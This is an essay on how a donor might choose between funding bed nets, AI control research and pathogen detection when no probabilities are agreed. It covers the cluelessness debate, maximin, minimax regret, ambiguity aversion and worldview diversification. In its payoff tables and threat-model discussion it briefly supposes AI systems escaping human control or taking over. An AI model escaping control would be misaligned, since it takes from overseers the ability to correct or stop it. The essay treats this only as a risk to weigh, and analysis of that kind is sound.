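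The Effective Altruism Forum held an essay competition in August 2026 for critiques of this argument. According to Aldred and Tremlett's *Results* (2026), it received 76 essays, judged by DiGiovanni, Mogensen and the researcher Jesse Clifton. The judges awarded prizes but withheld the largest, worth up to $50,000, because no essay had significantly changed their minds. This is only weak evidence that the critics failed, since two of the three judges had published arguments for cluelessness themselves.

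### Obvious cases and rules of thumb

Many critics reject the first premise as too demanding, since people regularly choose well by following rules of thumb without asking what a perfect reasoner would think. DiGiovanni answers that someone who relies on a rule for impartial reasons needs some grounds for believing that it leads to better consequences overall. "Support programmes backed by randomised trials" is a good rule for a donor who wants to save children from malaria, but the donor would still have to work out whether following it also makes the next million years go better, which was the original question.

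Other critics appeal to obvious cases. They say something must be wrong with an argument if it implies that nobody can tell whether kindness is better than cruelty. In the discussion thread, someone asked DiGiovanni whether he had ever done anything he could justify as better than the alternative on impartial grounds, even something as simple as not kicking a puppy. He said he thought not. He does think people should refrain from kicking puppies, but for other reasons, such as that it is cruel. In his view, nobody can directly see which act has better total consequences, because the consequences are far too complex for intuition to add up reliably.

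*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, an essay, compares this position to radical scepticism. Nobody can prove to a sceptic's satisfaction that the world outside our minds exists, but most people still believe in it, and they seem reasonable to do so. Perhaps donors can similarly go on believing that saving a child makes the world better.

DiGiovanni thinks people can trust their judgement about everyday matters when they understand how things work and have often succeeded in similar cases. Someone who buys food for a hungry friend has both reasons to expect the friend to feel better. Nobody has either reason to trust their predictions of what the world will be like after superintelligent AI or the settlement of space. This is a good answer to the comparison with scepticism, but it makes the argument depend more on the third premise, because it accepts that people can make justified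 comparisons when they know enough. DiGiovanni says he probably would not be clueless in an artificial case where an act's effects stayed sealed inside a box.

### Whether beliefs need a number

The second premise would fail if people always ought to have precise probabilities. Adam Elga, who defended giving equal weight to people one considers equally reliable, has also argued that probabilities should be precise. Suppose a woman thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is anywhere from 10% to 80%. A friend offers her two bets in quick succession, and she knows that both are coming. The first pays her $15 if it stays dry and costs her $10 if it rains. The second pays $15 if it rains and costs $10 if it stays dry. If she takes both, she gains $5 whether or not it rains.

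At an 80% chance of rain, the first bet has an expected value of −$5. At 10%, the second has an expected value of −$7.50. Maximality therefore allows her to refuse each bet when it is offered, so she can turn down a free $5 without breaking the rule. Someone with a single probability of rain would always accept at least one of the bets. Defenders of imprecise credences can reply that she should judge the two decisions together, as a plan, and maximality does rule out the plan of refusing both. But they then have to explain why she may refuse each bet on its own but not both.

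Caspar Hare raises another objection. Suppose someone can't rank a trip to Rome against a new piano, and adding $5 to either wouldn't settle the choice. A coin toss determines which prize goes in the left box and which in the right, and then somebody adds $5 to the left one. Surely the person should take the left box, since it offers the same chances plus $5. But if they looked inside, they would be choosing either between Rome plus $5 and the piano or between the piano plus $5 and Rome, and they would have no preference in either case. So they should apparently prefer the left box even though they know they wouldn't if they saw what was inside. Christian Tarsney, Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears have found a similar conflict in choices that affect several people.

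DiGiovanni replies, correctly, that the donor can't tell from this whether nets or research has the better expected consequences. Elga's and Hare's cases show that refusing to rank options has drawbacks, but they don't show how to rank these two. A donor persuaded by Elga would still have to choose a precise probability that nets raise extinction risk, and in the table above a change of one in 10 billion either way can reverse the choice between nets and research. DiGiovanni thinks any such probability would be arbitrary.

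Gregory Lewis has suggested that people's guesses need only be slightly better than chance to be worth following. Good forecasters beat chance on difficult political questions, and judging which grants help the world may use the same skills. DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* replies that success at forecasting politics doesn't show how precise anyone should be about completely unfamiliar subjects. People's guesses may also be biased, for example if researchers mostly think of the risks they find interesting. This possibility weakens Lewis's case but doesn't refute it, since biased guesses can still be better than chance.

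Two of the prize-winning essays accept that credences can be imprecise and look for guidance anyway. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) objects that the verdict of maximality can change abruptly. If 1,000 probabilities in the set favour nets and none favours wishes, nets are better, but adding one probability that favours wishes leaves the donor with no reason to prefer either. Vinding thinks preferences should come in degrees, and suggests taking the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected values and dividing it by half the sum of the ranges' widths. A score of 1 or more means that the ranges don't overlap.

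In the table, nets range from −8,000 to 12,000 lives, while wishes stay at zero. Dividing the midpoint of the nets range (2,000) by half its width (10,000) gives nets a score of 0.2, which is a weak preference. But the score depends entirely on the two ends of the range. If the lowest total were −14,000, the midpoint would be −1,000 and the score would favour wishes. Clifton made this point more generally when judging the essay, saying that the boundaries of anyone's set are hopelessly fuzzy. The fuzziness is a problem for maximality as well. *Resource guide* (DiGiovanni, 2025) lists as a common objection that drawing a boundary around a set is as arbitrary as picking one number.

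*Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (Thornley, 2026), the winning essay, argues that donors can rule out some options even with imprecise credences. Suppose there are two plausible views of the future and three grants, with these invented values.

| | First view | Second view |
|---|---|---|
| Grant A | 100 | 0 |
| Grant B | 0 | 100 |
| Grant C | 40 | 40 |
| Tossing a coin between A and B | 50 | 50 |

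Neither A nor B beats C on both views, so maximality allows C if these are the only options. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B has a higher expected value than C on both views. A donor who can toss a coin is therefore justified in rejecting C, and at least some acts are better than others.

Applying this to real grants is difficult, because the donor has to know that a grant isn't the best on any reasonable view. Thornley proposed testing a grant by comparing it with slight variations on either side, but in the discussion under the essay he seems to have accepted that the test doesn't rule options out. Clifton liked the argument but was unmoved by it, because an act that is best on one view may be terrible on another. For example, it might be best on one reasonable view to keep working for a relatively responsible AI company, and on another to leave and campaign for a pause. Clifton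 would rather follow other moral considerations than rely on such weak support.

### How unknown effects bear on the AI grant

DiGiovanni's main example for the third premise is a project to reduce existential risk from AI. He says people are unaware of too much to know how good or bad broad outcomes such as an AI takeover would be compared with the alternatives, or whether a particular project makes those outcomes more or less likely. When he put reasonable ranges of estimates into a model of such a project, the project did good in the model under some estimates and harm under others.

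Anna thought the research the donor would fund would cut the total risk by four in a million, and Boris thought one in a million. Suppose the research also helps companies build powerful AI sooner, and that this raises the risk by between 0.5 and three in a million. The overall effect is then between a cut of 3.5 in a million and an increase of two in a million. If the donor also isn't sure that a future under human control would be better than one that AI systems controlled, then even reducing the risk might do harm. This reasoning covers only effects that someone has already thought of. DiGiovanni notes that people trying to do the most good have repeatedly discovered new considerations that made a seemingly helpful project look harmful, and he expects them to discover more.

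A common answer is that unknown effects cancel out. MacAskill, for example, accepts that any act might do great harm in the distant future, but thinks it is as likely to do unexpected good, so people can decide based on the effects they can estimate. DiGiovanni objects that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall isn't the same as knowing that they cancel out. If the donor discovered a new way for the research to backfire, that would be some evidence about the other effects nobody has thought of yet, and the donor could no longer treat them as evenly balanced.

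A reader, Robi Rahman, replied that this is good news, because people who learn from new discoveries which way their estimates are wrong can correct them and act on the corrected estimates. DiGiovanni answered that some discoveries are reasons to raise an estimate and others to lower it, and that it isn't clear what correction they support overall. Both seem right about some cases. A donor who learns that a specific line of research mostly speeds up AI should value it less, but one who learns only that past estimates were often wrong can't tell whether to raise or lower the current ones.

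The cancelling would also have to be very exact. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the benefit of buying nets disappears if their hidden effects raise extinction risk by just one in 50 billion. On the experts' figures, the AI grant cuts the risk by about three in 10 million, so its hidden effects would have to be 15,000 times as large to cancel its benefit. This margin gives the grant some protection against small side effects, and may be the best reason for someone who accepts the case for the far future to fund work aimed at it directly. But research on powerful AI is also much more likely than bed nets to have a large effect on the future, and that effect could be harmful.

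### Setting aside what nobody can know

If the hidden effects neither cancel nor give any guidance, perhaps the donor should ignore them. Kollin and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a theory called bracketing, under which people should base their decisions on the consequences they are not clueless about. The donor has good evidence that a child who sleeps under a net is less likely to die of malaria, but no idea whether the net will make life better or worse for people in the year 3000. Under bracketing, the donor should leave those people out of the decision.

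DiGiovanni accepts that a donor who finds this convincing should arguably favour projects with near-term benefits. Bracketing restores much of the case for measured interventions that Mogensen's argument took away, because direct effects matter again and trials are a good way to learn about them. It helps the case for the AI grant only if the donor has a justified view about whether the grant helps or harms. A donor who is confident that the research would protect people alive today could still count the 2,460 lives it saves on the experts' figures, but one who can't tell whether it would protect them or speed up the danger would have to set it aside.

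Before asking whether they are clueless, donors must decide what to group together, which is the hard part. Suppose a project would certainly reduce Dev's welfare by one unit. On one view of its other effects, Eva gains ten units and Finn loses five. On the other view, Finn gains ten and Eva loses five.

| | First view | Second view |
|---|---|---|
| Dev | −1 | −1 |
| Eva | +10 | −5 |
| Finn | −5 | +10 |
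| Total | +4 | +4 |

Bottom-up bracketing considers each person separately. The donor is clueless about Eva and Finn, which leaves only Dev, whom the project harms, so the donor should reject it. Top-down bracketing starts with the largest group for which the answer is clear. Here that is all three people, who together gain four units on either view, so the donor should go ahead. Kollin and colleagues rejected the bottom-up version, but a prize-winning essay by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially defended it on the grounds that reasons to help come from individual people. The essay argues that if Dev has a complaint and nobody else clearly has one, a favourable total shouldn't override it.

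Bottom-up bracketing has trouble with people who don't exist yet. Mogensen noted in his comments on the essay that the method's verdicts seem to depend on how the donor identifies these people. Suppose buying nets would cause a different person to be born in a certain house in 2100. If the donor describes that child as "whoever is born there if I buy the nets", then buying nets affects the child in a definite way. If the donor instead describes the child as "the next child born in that house", the child may be better or worse off, and the donor is clueless again. DiGiovanni is pessimistic for a similar reason. He thinks nets are good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so the donor would still have to weigh these people against each other.

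Bracketing also leaves in unmeasured effects that the donor can estimate. No trial of bed nets has counted the animals that the survivors will eat, but those animals will live within decades, and the donor may have a reasonable idea of how many there will be. If so, ignoring them because GiveWell's model leaves them out would misjudge what the donor knows. So bracketing may favour measured giving in general, but it doesn't show that GiveWell's estimate includes the right effects.

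### Reasons for giving that would remain

DiGiovanni's conclusion applies to impartial altruism and to other values that depend on consequences everywhere and forever. Even if he is right, donors can have other reasons to give. He mentions the virtue of compassion and the rule of being honest. Someone moved by the thought of a child shivering with malaria has a reason to buy a bed net, whatever its effect on the distant future. So does someone who thinks it unfair that children die because their parents can't afford a cheap net.

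A donor could also decide to care mainly about people alive today, and judge the AI grant by its expected effect on them. Someone who got rich from an AI company might feel a special responsibility to protect others from its products, much as a factory owner should pay to clean up a river the factory polluted.

These reasons don't support every proposal equally. DiGiovanni compares preventing AI misalignment with studying a branch of philosophy that helps nobody. Most people would say the first is clearly better, but he thinks that judgement depends on its total consequences being better. The case for bed nets depends less on total consequences, because most people would see a reason to save a child even if they had never thought about the far future. So if the argument from unawareness succeeds, it weakens the case for AI research more than the case for nets. It also removes the claim that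 first attracted many donors to nets, which is that they do more good overall than the alternatives.

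## Rules for choosing without agreed probabilities

To maximise the expected value of the $10 million, the donor needs a probability for each outcome, and the experts disagree about those probabilities. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed several rules that require less information.

These rules can be tried on the choice in the table. The table shows the expected number of lives, in thousands, that each proposal would save in each of three possible states of the world, counting only people alive today.

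| | AI escaping control is the right threat model | A misused pathogen is the right threat model | Neither is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AI control research | 20 | −4 | 0 |
| Pathogen detection | 3 | 12 | 1 |

The figures for nets come from GiveWell's estimate, and the rest are invented. The 20 fits the earlier assumptions if there is a 25% chance of extinction when the AI threat model is right. Removing 0.001% of that risk then saves 0.25 × 0.00001 × 8.2 billion, or about 20,000 lives. The −4 represents research that also speeds up dangerous technology, for instance by making AI systems better at helping someone design a pathogen. Detection does some good in every state because it also catches ordinary outbreaks.

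Three donors who accept every number in this table can still choose differently. Their credences are in the order of the columns above.

| Credences | Nets | AI research | Detection | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.3 | Detection |
| 0.3, 0.05, 0.65 | 2 | 5.8 | 2.15 | AI research |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | 2 | 0.32 | 1.26 | Nets |

Each donor's credences add up to 1, and each picks the option with the highest expected value, so none of them has made a mistake in reasoning. Their views aren't far-fetched either. Assuming a 25% chance of extinction if the AI threat model is right, a credence of 0.1 in the model implies a 2.5% risk, close to the AI experts' median of 3%. A credence of 0.02 implies a 0.5% risk, close to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

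Maximality excludes an option only if another option does better on every admissible set of credences. If the donor can't dismiss any of the three sets, maximality excludes nothing, because each option does best on one of them. The main objection to maximality is that it so often fails to narrow the choice.

Maximality can still show which disagreement matters. If the donor could dismiss the last set, in which neither threat model is likely to be right, detection would do better than nets on both remaining sets, so maximality would exclude nets. Detection beats nets when twice the credence in the AI threat model plus eleven times the credence in the pathogen model exceeds 1. A donor deciding whether to consider nets at all can therefore concentrate on whether the pathogen model might deserve a credence of around 9% or more.

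### Choosing by the worst case

Under the maximin rule, a person chooses the option whose worst possible result is best. The worst results here are 2 for nets, −4 for AI research and 1 for detection, so the donor buys nets. Dividing the money wouldn't improve the worst result, because if neither threat model is right, every dollar moved away from nets saves fewer lives.

A central objection to maximin is that it considers only the state with the lowest payoffs (Puppe and Schlag, 2006). Under maximin, the donor in the table would still have to buy nets if AI research could save 20 million lives instead of 20,000. A donor who became 99% sure of the AI threat model would also make the same choice as one who thought it almost impossible, as long as the other states remained possible.

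Such caution makes sense in chess, where an opponent will look for the most damaging reply. It may make some sense against terrorists, who can look for gaps in a country's defences. But no opponent looks at where this donor gives $10 million and then chooses whether AI systems will escape control.

Maximin also gives a different answer if the donor counts total survivors. If the AI threat model is right, a 25% chance of extinction means about two billion expected deaths. If the pathogen threat is less deadly than this, the AI state is the worst one whatever the donor does. Under maximin, the donor should then fund AI research, because it does the most good in that state.

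Puppe and Schlag's results make it harder to defend basing the choice on that one state. In 1954 the mathematician John Milnor listed conditions that a reasonable rule might meet and showed that only maximin meets them all. Puppe and Schlag found that this result holds if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. If some states are always worse than all the others, a rule that ignores the bad states also meets Milnor's conditions. The donor who counts total survivors is in that position, because no grant could make the AI state as good as a world without the threat.

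### Choosing by the largest regret

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested a less pessimistic rule in 1951, called minimax regret. An option's regret in a given state is how much less it achieves than the best available option would have achieved in that state. Under Savage's rule, a person chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

If AI escaping control is the right threat model, the best option saves 20,000 lives and nets save 2,000, so the regret from buying nets is 18,000 lives. The table gives all the regrets in thousands of lives. It also includes the option of splitting the money equally between AI research and detection, assuming that half the money saves half as many lives.

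| | AI threat model right | Pathogen threat model right | Neither right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 18 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| AI research | 0 | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| Detection | 17 | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| Half AI research, half detection | 8.5 | 8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |

A donor who has to choose a single proposal would narrowly favor AI research. Splitting the money between AI research and detection cuts the largest regret almost in half, because each does well where the other does badly. The largest regret is smallest, at about 8.2, when AI research gets about 51.5% of the money, detection gets the rest, and nets get nothing.

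Manski (2009), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, showed that minimax regret leads to divided allocations in a large class of planning problems, not just in the example with invented numbers. Suppose everyone in a city has a fatal disease, and doctors know that one of two drugs cures it but have no idea which. Giving everyone the same drug would save either the whole city or nobody, while giving each drug to half the patients would be certain to save half.

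Manski's *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (2025) discusses the objection some people would have to treating identical patients differently. Dividing treatments has a further advantage when patients arrive in successive groups, because doctors can see which drug worked and give it to the next group. Manski calls this adaptive diversification. A donor who splits money between AI research and detection can't count on the same benefit, since neither grant is likely to produce a result as clear as a cured patient. Some large funders divide their budgets anyway, for reasons that don't depend on regret.

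The rule's main weakness is that an option's regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose someone offers the donor a fourth proposal, a vaccine factory that would save 15,000 lives if the pathogen threat model is right and none otherwise. The donor still has to choose one proposal. The factory's largest regret is 20, so the donor won't choose it. But because it would be the best option in the pathogen state, it raises the largest regret from AI research to 19, while the largest regret from detection stays at 17. Under the rule, the donor should now fund detection instead of AI research, although nothing about either has changed.

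This can't happen to someone who maximises expected value, because a new option doesn't alter the expected value of the old ones. Defenders of regret can say that it should depend on the alternatives, since a donor who could have built the factory has missed a better opportunity. It is less clear what to do if the factory's owners withdrew their offer last month. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, point out that in a series of decisions, it isn't obvious whether opportunities already given up should count as options. The donor would choose detection if the factory counts and AI research if it doesn't.

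Minimax regret also lets large claimed benefits dominate the allocation. If the 20 in the payoff table were 200, the best division would give about 92% of the money to AI research, however unlikely the AI threat model was. An advocate could get this result by claiming a bigger benefit, without any evidence that the threat is real. With the credences of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96, the equal split saves only 790 lives in expectation, compared with 2,000 for nets.

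### Preferring known odds

Many people want to give some weight to probabilities but trust some of them more than others. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) illustrates this with a choice between two urns. One contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other contains 100 balls that are red or black in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 for drawing a ball of a chosen colour.

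With either urn, people typically don't care whether they bet on red or black. But Ellsberg reported that most would rather bet on the known urn than the unknown one, whichever colour they were betting on. He relied on informal answers, though he noted that an almost identical experiment by John Chipman strongly supported them.

No probabilities fit these choices. Preferring the known urn when betting on red suggests that the person thinks red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, and preferring it when betting on black suggests the same about black. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances can't both be below 50%.

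The choices also conflict with Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two bets shouldn't depend on what happens in cases where both pay the same. Suppose someone marks each ball with the urn it came from, then mixes all 200 together. The bettor would rather win on known-urn reds than on unknown-urn reds. By the sure-thing principle, this preference should hold if unknown-urn blacks also win under both bets. The bettor would also rather win on known-urn blacks than on unknown-urn blacks, and this preference should hold if known-urn reds also win under both. The bettor should therefore prefer winning on any ball from the known urn to winning on any ball from the unknown one, even though each of those bets wins on exactly 100 of the 200 balls.

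Ellsberg thought many reasonable people would keep their preferences even after seeing that those preferences conflicted with Savage's rules. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa thought these people just needed more practice in following the rules.

This dislike of unknown probabilities is called ambiguity aversion. One way to model it is to value each option at

α × (lowest expected value) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value),

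where the lowest and highest are taken over the admissible sets of credences, and a person with an α above 0.5 is averse to ambiguity. On the three sets above, nets are always worth 2, while AI research ranges from 0.32 to 5.8. The donor should buy nets if α is above about 0.69 and fund AI research if it is lower. Detection, which ranges from 1.26 to 2.3, never comes first. So even on this calculation, a mild aversion to ambiguity isn't enough to make nets the best choice.

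The calculation treats doing nothing as the safe baseline and measures the difference the money makes. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that ambiguity aversion favours nets only when people judge their giving this way. Nobody knows how likely humanity is to go extinct, so the future is ambiguous whatever the donor does. A grant that lowers the risk might make the future less ambiguous, and Greaves and colleagues see no particular reason to expect the opposite.

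The same formula shows how this can reverse the choice. Measured by expected survivors worldwide, the bleakest of the three sets of credences is the one that gives the AI threat model a 0.3 chance, because it implies about 600 million expected deaths from AI alone. Under that set, AI research saves 5,800 lives and nets save 2,000. Nets do better under the most hopeful set, which gives the AI threat model a 0.02 chance. Greater aversion to ambiguity puts more weight on the bleakest set and so strengthens the case for prevention. An ambiguity-averse donor should fund AI research at any α above about 0.31.

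Greaves and colleagues also object that donors who care about the ambiguity of their own contribution can do worse together than they need to. In one of their examples, two women each choose between Ellsberg's urns, and one wins on black while the other wins on red. A win from the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win from the unknown urn does slightly more good, say the equivalent of saving 10.5. If both women choose the same urn, the same ball determines whether each wins.

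If each woman dislikes ambiguity enough, she will choose the known urn. Exactly one of them will win, so they will save 10 lives. If they had both chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would still have won, and they would have done as much good as saving 10.5 lives. The ambiguity about each woman's own result disappears when they add the results together. Greaves and colleagues conclude that preferring known odds for one's own contribution isn't purely benevolent. They suggest that people with this preference may partly want their own lives to be meaningful, and they leave open whether that is wrong.

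Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* distinguishes ambiguity aversion from fear of a terrible outcome for the world and from dislike of achieving nothing. A donor who doesn't want to gamble with charity would benefit from deciding which of the three they mean before using a formula.

### Testing a plan in many futures

Engineers and planners often face this kind of uncertainty, but they can change their plans as well as choose among them. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for them called robust decision making. As *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains, planners use computer models to test a proposed plan under a very large number of different assumptions, instead of starting from a best estimate of the future. They then look for the conditions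 in which the plan fails, revise it to cope with them, and test it again.

One of the largest applications of robust decision making has been on the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people in seven American states. The river's future flow depends on how the climate changes. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) calls this deep uncertainty, because nobody can say how likely different conditions are, the people involved have conflicting priorities, and the results of decisions are hard to predict. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river with the states, used the method in a study it finished in 2012.

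Its analysts combined many possible patterns of river flow with different levels of demand and ways of running the dams to produce 23,508 futures up to 2060. They defined failure as the water in Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, falling below 1,000 feet above sea level. Existing management was vulnerable if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long run and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) Similar conditions had occurred before, so planners couldn't dismiss them as a quirk of the climate models.

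The analysts then tested four sets of projects, such as desalination, water reuse and conservation. In the model, managers began the next project on the list when lake levels or recent flows dropped below a threshold, rather than on a fixed date. In futures with declining flow, the two sets that most often kept Lake Mead safe cost about $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A set with more environmentally focused projects cost around $5 billion but protected the lake less well. No set did best in every future. The states and the bureau went ahead with projects that they were unlikely to regret in any future.

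Later modelling reintroduced probabilities in a more manageable form. It suggested that if managers thought a severe decline in the river's flow was about 30% likely, probably none of the projects on the list would be enough, and they would need bigger changes such as new ways of pricing water. To use this result, the managers only had to agree on whether the probability was above or below 30%.

The donor could use the same approach to improve the AI grant. In the payoff table, the grant does harm if the pathogen threat model is right, because the research also speeds up dangerous technology. Suppose the researchers agree not to publish methods that would make AI systems more capable, and this changes the grant's payoffs from 20, −4 and 0 to 18, 0 and 0. The revised grant does better than the original whenever the donor's credence in the pathogen threat model is more than half their credence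 in the AI one, so the donor can make this improvement without settling which threat model is right.

The method works less well without a good model to run. Water engineers know how rain and snow become river flow, and they have records to test their models against. But a donor could vary the numbers in the payoff table 23,508 times and learn nothing about whether AI systems will escape control. Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds can also mislead, because it treats them all as equally likely. Nets will look robust if an analyst simulates 900 futures without an AI threat and 100 with one, but they may not if the analyst simulates equal numbers of each.

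### Which states belong in the table

All these rules take the list of states as given, but experts who disagree about threat models also disagree about that list. Without the pathogen column, the largest regret from AI research would fall from 16 to 2, and AI research would be by far the best choice. Without the AI column, the largest regret from detection would be 1. Whoever draws up the table can therefore decide the result by choosing which states to include.

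Boris thought that people misusing AI, for instance to seize power, were a greater danger than AI systems escaping control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise distinguish loss of control from human misuse, failures within organisations and competition that leads to unsafe deployment, and note that these dangers may need different safeguards. The payoff table's "neither" column, where neither threat model is right, includes the world in which Boris is right, and the table lists AI control research as doing no harm there.

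But AI systems that reliably obey could be very useful to a dictator. Suppose the donor adds a column for Boris's threat model, in which AI control research causes 40,000 deaths in expectation and the other grants do as much good as they do when neither threat is real. The largest regret from AI control research rises to 42, and that from splitting the money equally between it and detection rises from 8.5 to 21.5. Detection is now the best of the four options because its largest regret is still 17.

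Giving every state the same probability doesn't avoid the problem. With the original three columns, AI research and detection tie at an average of about 5,300 lives. If the donor divides the AI column into two versions of the same threat with the same payoffs, AI research averages 9,000 and detection 4,750. If the donor divides the "neither" column instead, AI research averages 4,000 and detection 4,250.

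Maximin and minimax regret at least give the same answer when someone splits a column into identical parts, but they are very sensitive to new columns with extreme payoffs, and someone can always think of one. One possibility already discussed is that nets slightly raise extinction risk, causing a net loss of 8,000 expected lives. If the donor adds a column for this possibility and the other options do no harm in it, maximin no longer favours nets. To leave the column out, the donor has to judge that the possibility is too unlikely to matter, which is a judgement about probability. That judgement is also crude, because a slight change in how likely a state seems can take it from having no effect to determining where all the money goes.

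## Dividing the money and funding what works against several causes

A donor who can't tell which threat model is right could divide the $10 million among the proposals. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has divided its money this way for about a decade. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains why, using "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving, such as proven health programmes, work on catastrophic risks or campaigns for farm animals. Worldview diversification means putting substantial, though not necessarily equal, amounts of money behind each worldview that a funder finds highly plausible.

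Karnofsky started with the case against his own policy. At the time, GiveWell estimated that bed nets saved a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that each dollar spent on persuading companies to stop caging hens spared 200 hens. If each hen gains two years that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. Someone who values hens as much as people should therefore think the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good as nets. Someone who values people 100 times as much should still think the campaigns do 100 times as much good, while someone who thinks hens' suffering doesn't matter should consider the campaigns worthless. Very few views make the two about equally good, so one option is probably far better than the others, and a funder who maximises expected value might give all its money to the option it thinks is best.

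### Diminishing returns, and why they matter less to a small donor

Karnofsky's first reply was that each additional dollar given to a cause does less good. He guessed that in causes like AI risk, giving ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose a funder has ten units of money and ten plausible worldviews, and the first unit of money does 5 units of good if spent on the best worldview and 1 if spent on any other. Spending everything on the best achieves 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while spending one unit of money on each achieves 5 + 9 = 14.

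An equal split isn't the best one. If Karnofsky's guess holds at every level of spending, the funder does the most good by giving about 53% to the best worldview and 5% to each of the rest, which achieves 15.7 units. If the best worldview were 1,000 times as good, the other nine together should get only about 0.05% of the money. Karnofsky accepted that diminishing returns can't justify diversifying when one option is that much better. He thought the plausible worldviews were roughly comparable in value, but a donor who counts 10¹⁴ future lives will disagree, because on that assumption the AI grant does thousands of times as much good as nets.

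The reply also depends on the donor's budget. By the same guess, adding $10 million to a field that already receives $1 billion a year lowers the value of the next dollar by only about 0.7%, so the donor should give everything to the better option unless the two are almost equally good. The economist Steven Landsburg made a similar argument about ordinary giving in 1997. Someone who gives $100 to the charity they think is most urgent has hardly reduced the problem, so that charity should still be the most urgent when they give the next $100. Other donors already fund the alternatives. Karnofsky agreed that diversifying didn't make sense for someone giving $100,000 a year.

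A $10 million donation to a small field that receives only $20 million a year lowers the value of the next dollar there by about a quarter, which may be enough to make another option better.

A donor who relies on others to fund the alternatives may find that they are also waiting for someone else to pay. Open Philanthropy described a "giver's dilemma" in which Alice and Bob would each be willing to fully fund the same charity. If either learns that the other plans to give, they have a reason to give elsewhere, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait. The donor should at least ask the large funders what they intend to pay for before assuming that they will cover the rest.

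### Fairness, learning and cooperation

Karnofsky's argument from fairness treats worldviews as the values of different people, which evidence would not reconcile. Suppose ten people with different favourite causes must agree how to use a fortune before they know which of them will receive it. If the recipient spends it all on their own favourite cause, each person has a one in ten chance of getting 2 units of what they value, or 0.2 on average. If they agree to divide it equally among the causes, everyone gets 1 unit for certain. All ten should prefer to share, and Karnofsky thinks a very rich funder should act as if it had made such an agreement.

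This is more convincing for disputes about values than for disputes about facts. Anna and Boris both want to prevent an AI disaster, so they have no conflict of values for a bargain to settle. The result also depends on how many parties take part in the imaginary bargain. If global health is split into two worldviews, one about saving lives and one about raising incomes, global health gets two shares instead of one.

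Learning is a better reason to divide the money, at least for an organisation with staff. Karnofsky expected to change his mind about which worldview was best, as he had recently done on three important issues, and wanted people in place who could expand a programme quickly. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists took it seriously. When its leaders later became more worried about rapid AI progress, it already had grantmakers with experience and established organisations to fund. The invented donor has no staff, so they would gain little of this flexibility by dividing the $10 million and more by keeping some of it unspent.

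Karnofsky also expected that working on several causes would make the organisation useful to donors who disagreed with its best guess. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than its main funding partner, more than twice as much as the year before. Some of those donors might still have come if it had specialised, but a funder that worked only on AI would have had little to offer someone who wanted to prevent malaria.

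### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

The table combines figures from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) with one from its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). The last entry includes only the commitment to GiveWell's recommendations.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
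| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| Global health and wellbeing, including farm animals | | Over $400 million | At least $1 billion |

The 2025 figures add up to about $816 million, but Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion that year, so some grants apparently fall outside these categories. On this rough count, health and catastrophic risks received similar amounts in 2025 and will again in 2026. That may be a coincidence, because the organisation has explained the two increases separately. It is giving more to AI work because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and more to both health and catastrophic risks because it expects other wealthy donors to follow.

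Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) acknowledges that this expectation could be wrong. The money that reaches global health will depend on the price of very volatile assets, the share of those assets that owners give away soon, and the share of those gifts that goes to health. If each were half of what the organisation expects, the total would be an eighth of the expected amount.

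Coefficient Giving tries to divide its money so that the last dollar given to each grant does equal good within a cause and "sometimes across" causes. It still has to choose between worldviews when both could use the same money. In an earlier essay, the organization, then called Open Philanthropy, described its comparisons across causes as very intuitive and admitted that some grants might be impossible to compare in any strict sense. It had compared a think tank with a charity that gives cash to poor people by estimating how much extra money the think tank's work would bring them. Comparing AI research with bed nets in this way requires guessing how much the research reduces extinction risk.

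Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, suggested dividing the money into "buckets", one for each worldview. Each bucket's size would depend on how plausible the worldview was, how much was at stake if it was right, and what a fair agreement would give it. Critics of fixed shares object that good opportunities don't arrive in fixed proportions. Suppose a funder promises half its budget to nets, and the cost of saving a life then triples, as Berger thinks it could. The nets team would still have to spend its half, while the AI team might be turning away excellent proposals. The teams could trade, with one giving up money this year for more later, but they would have to agree on how much a dollar was worth to each.

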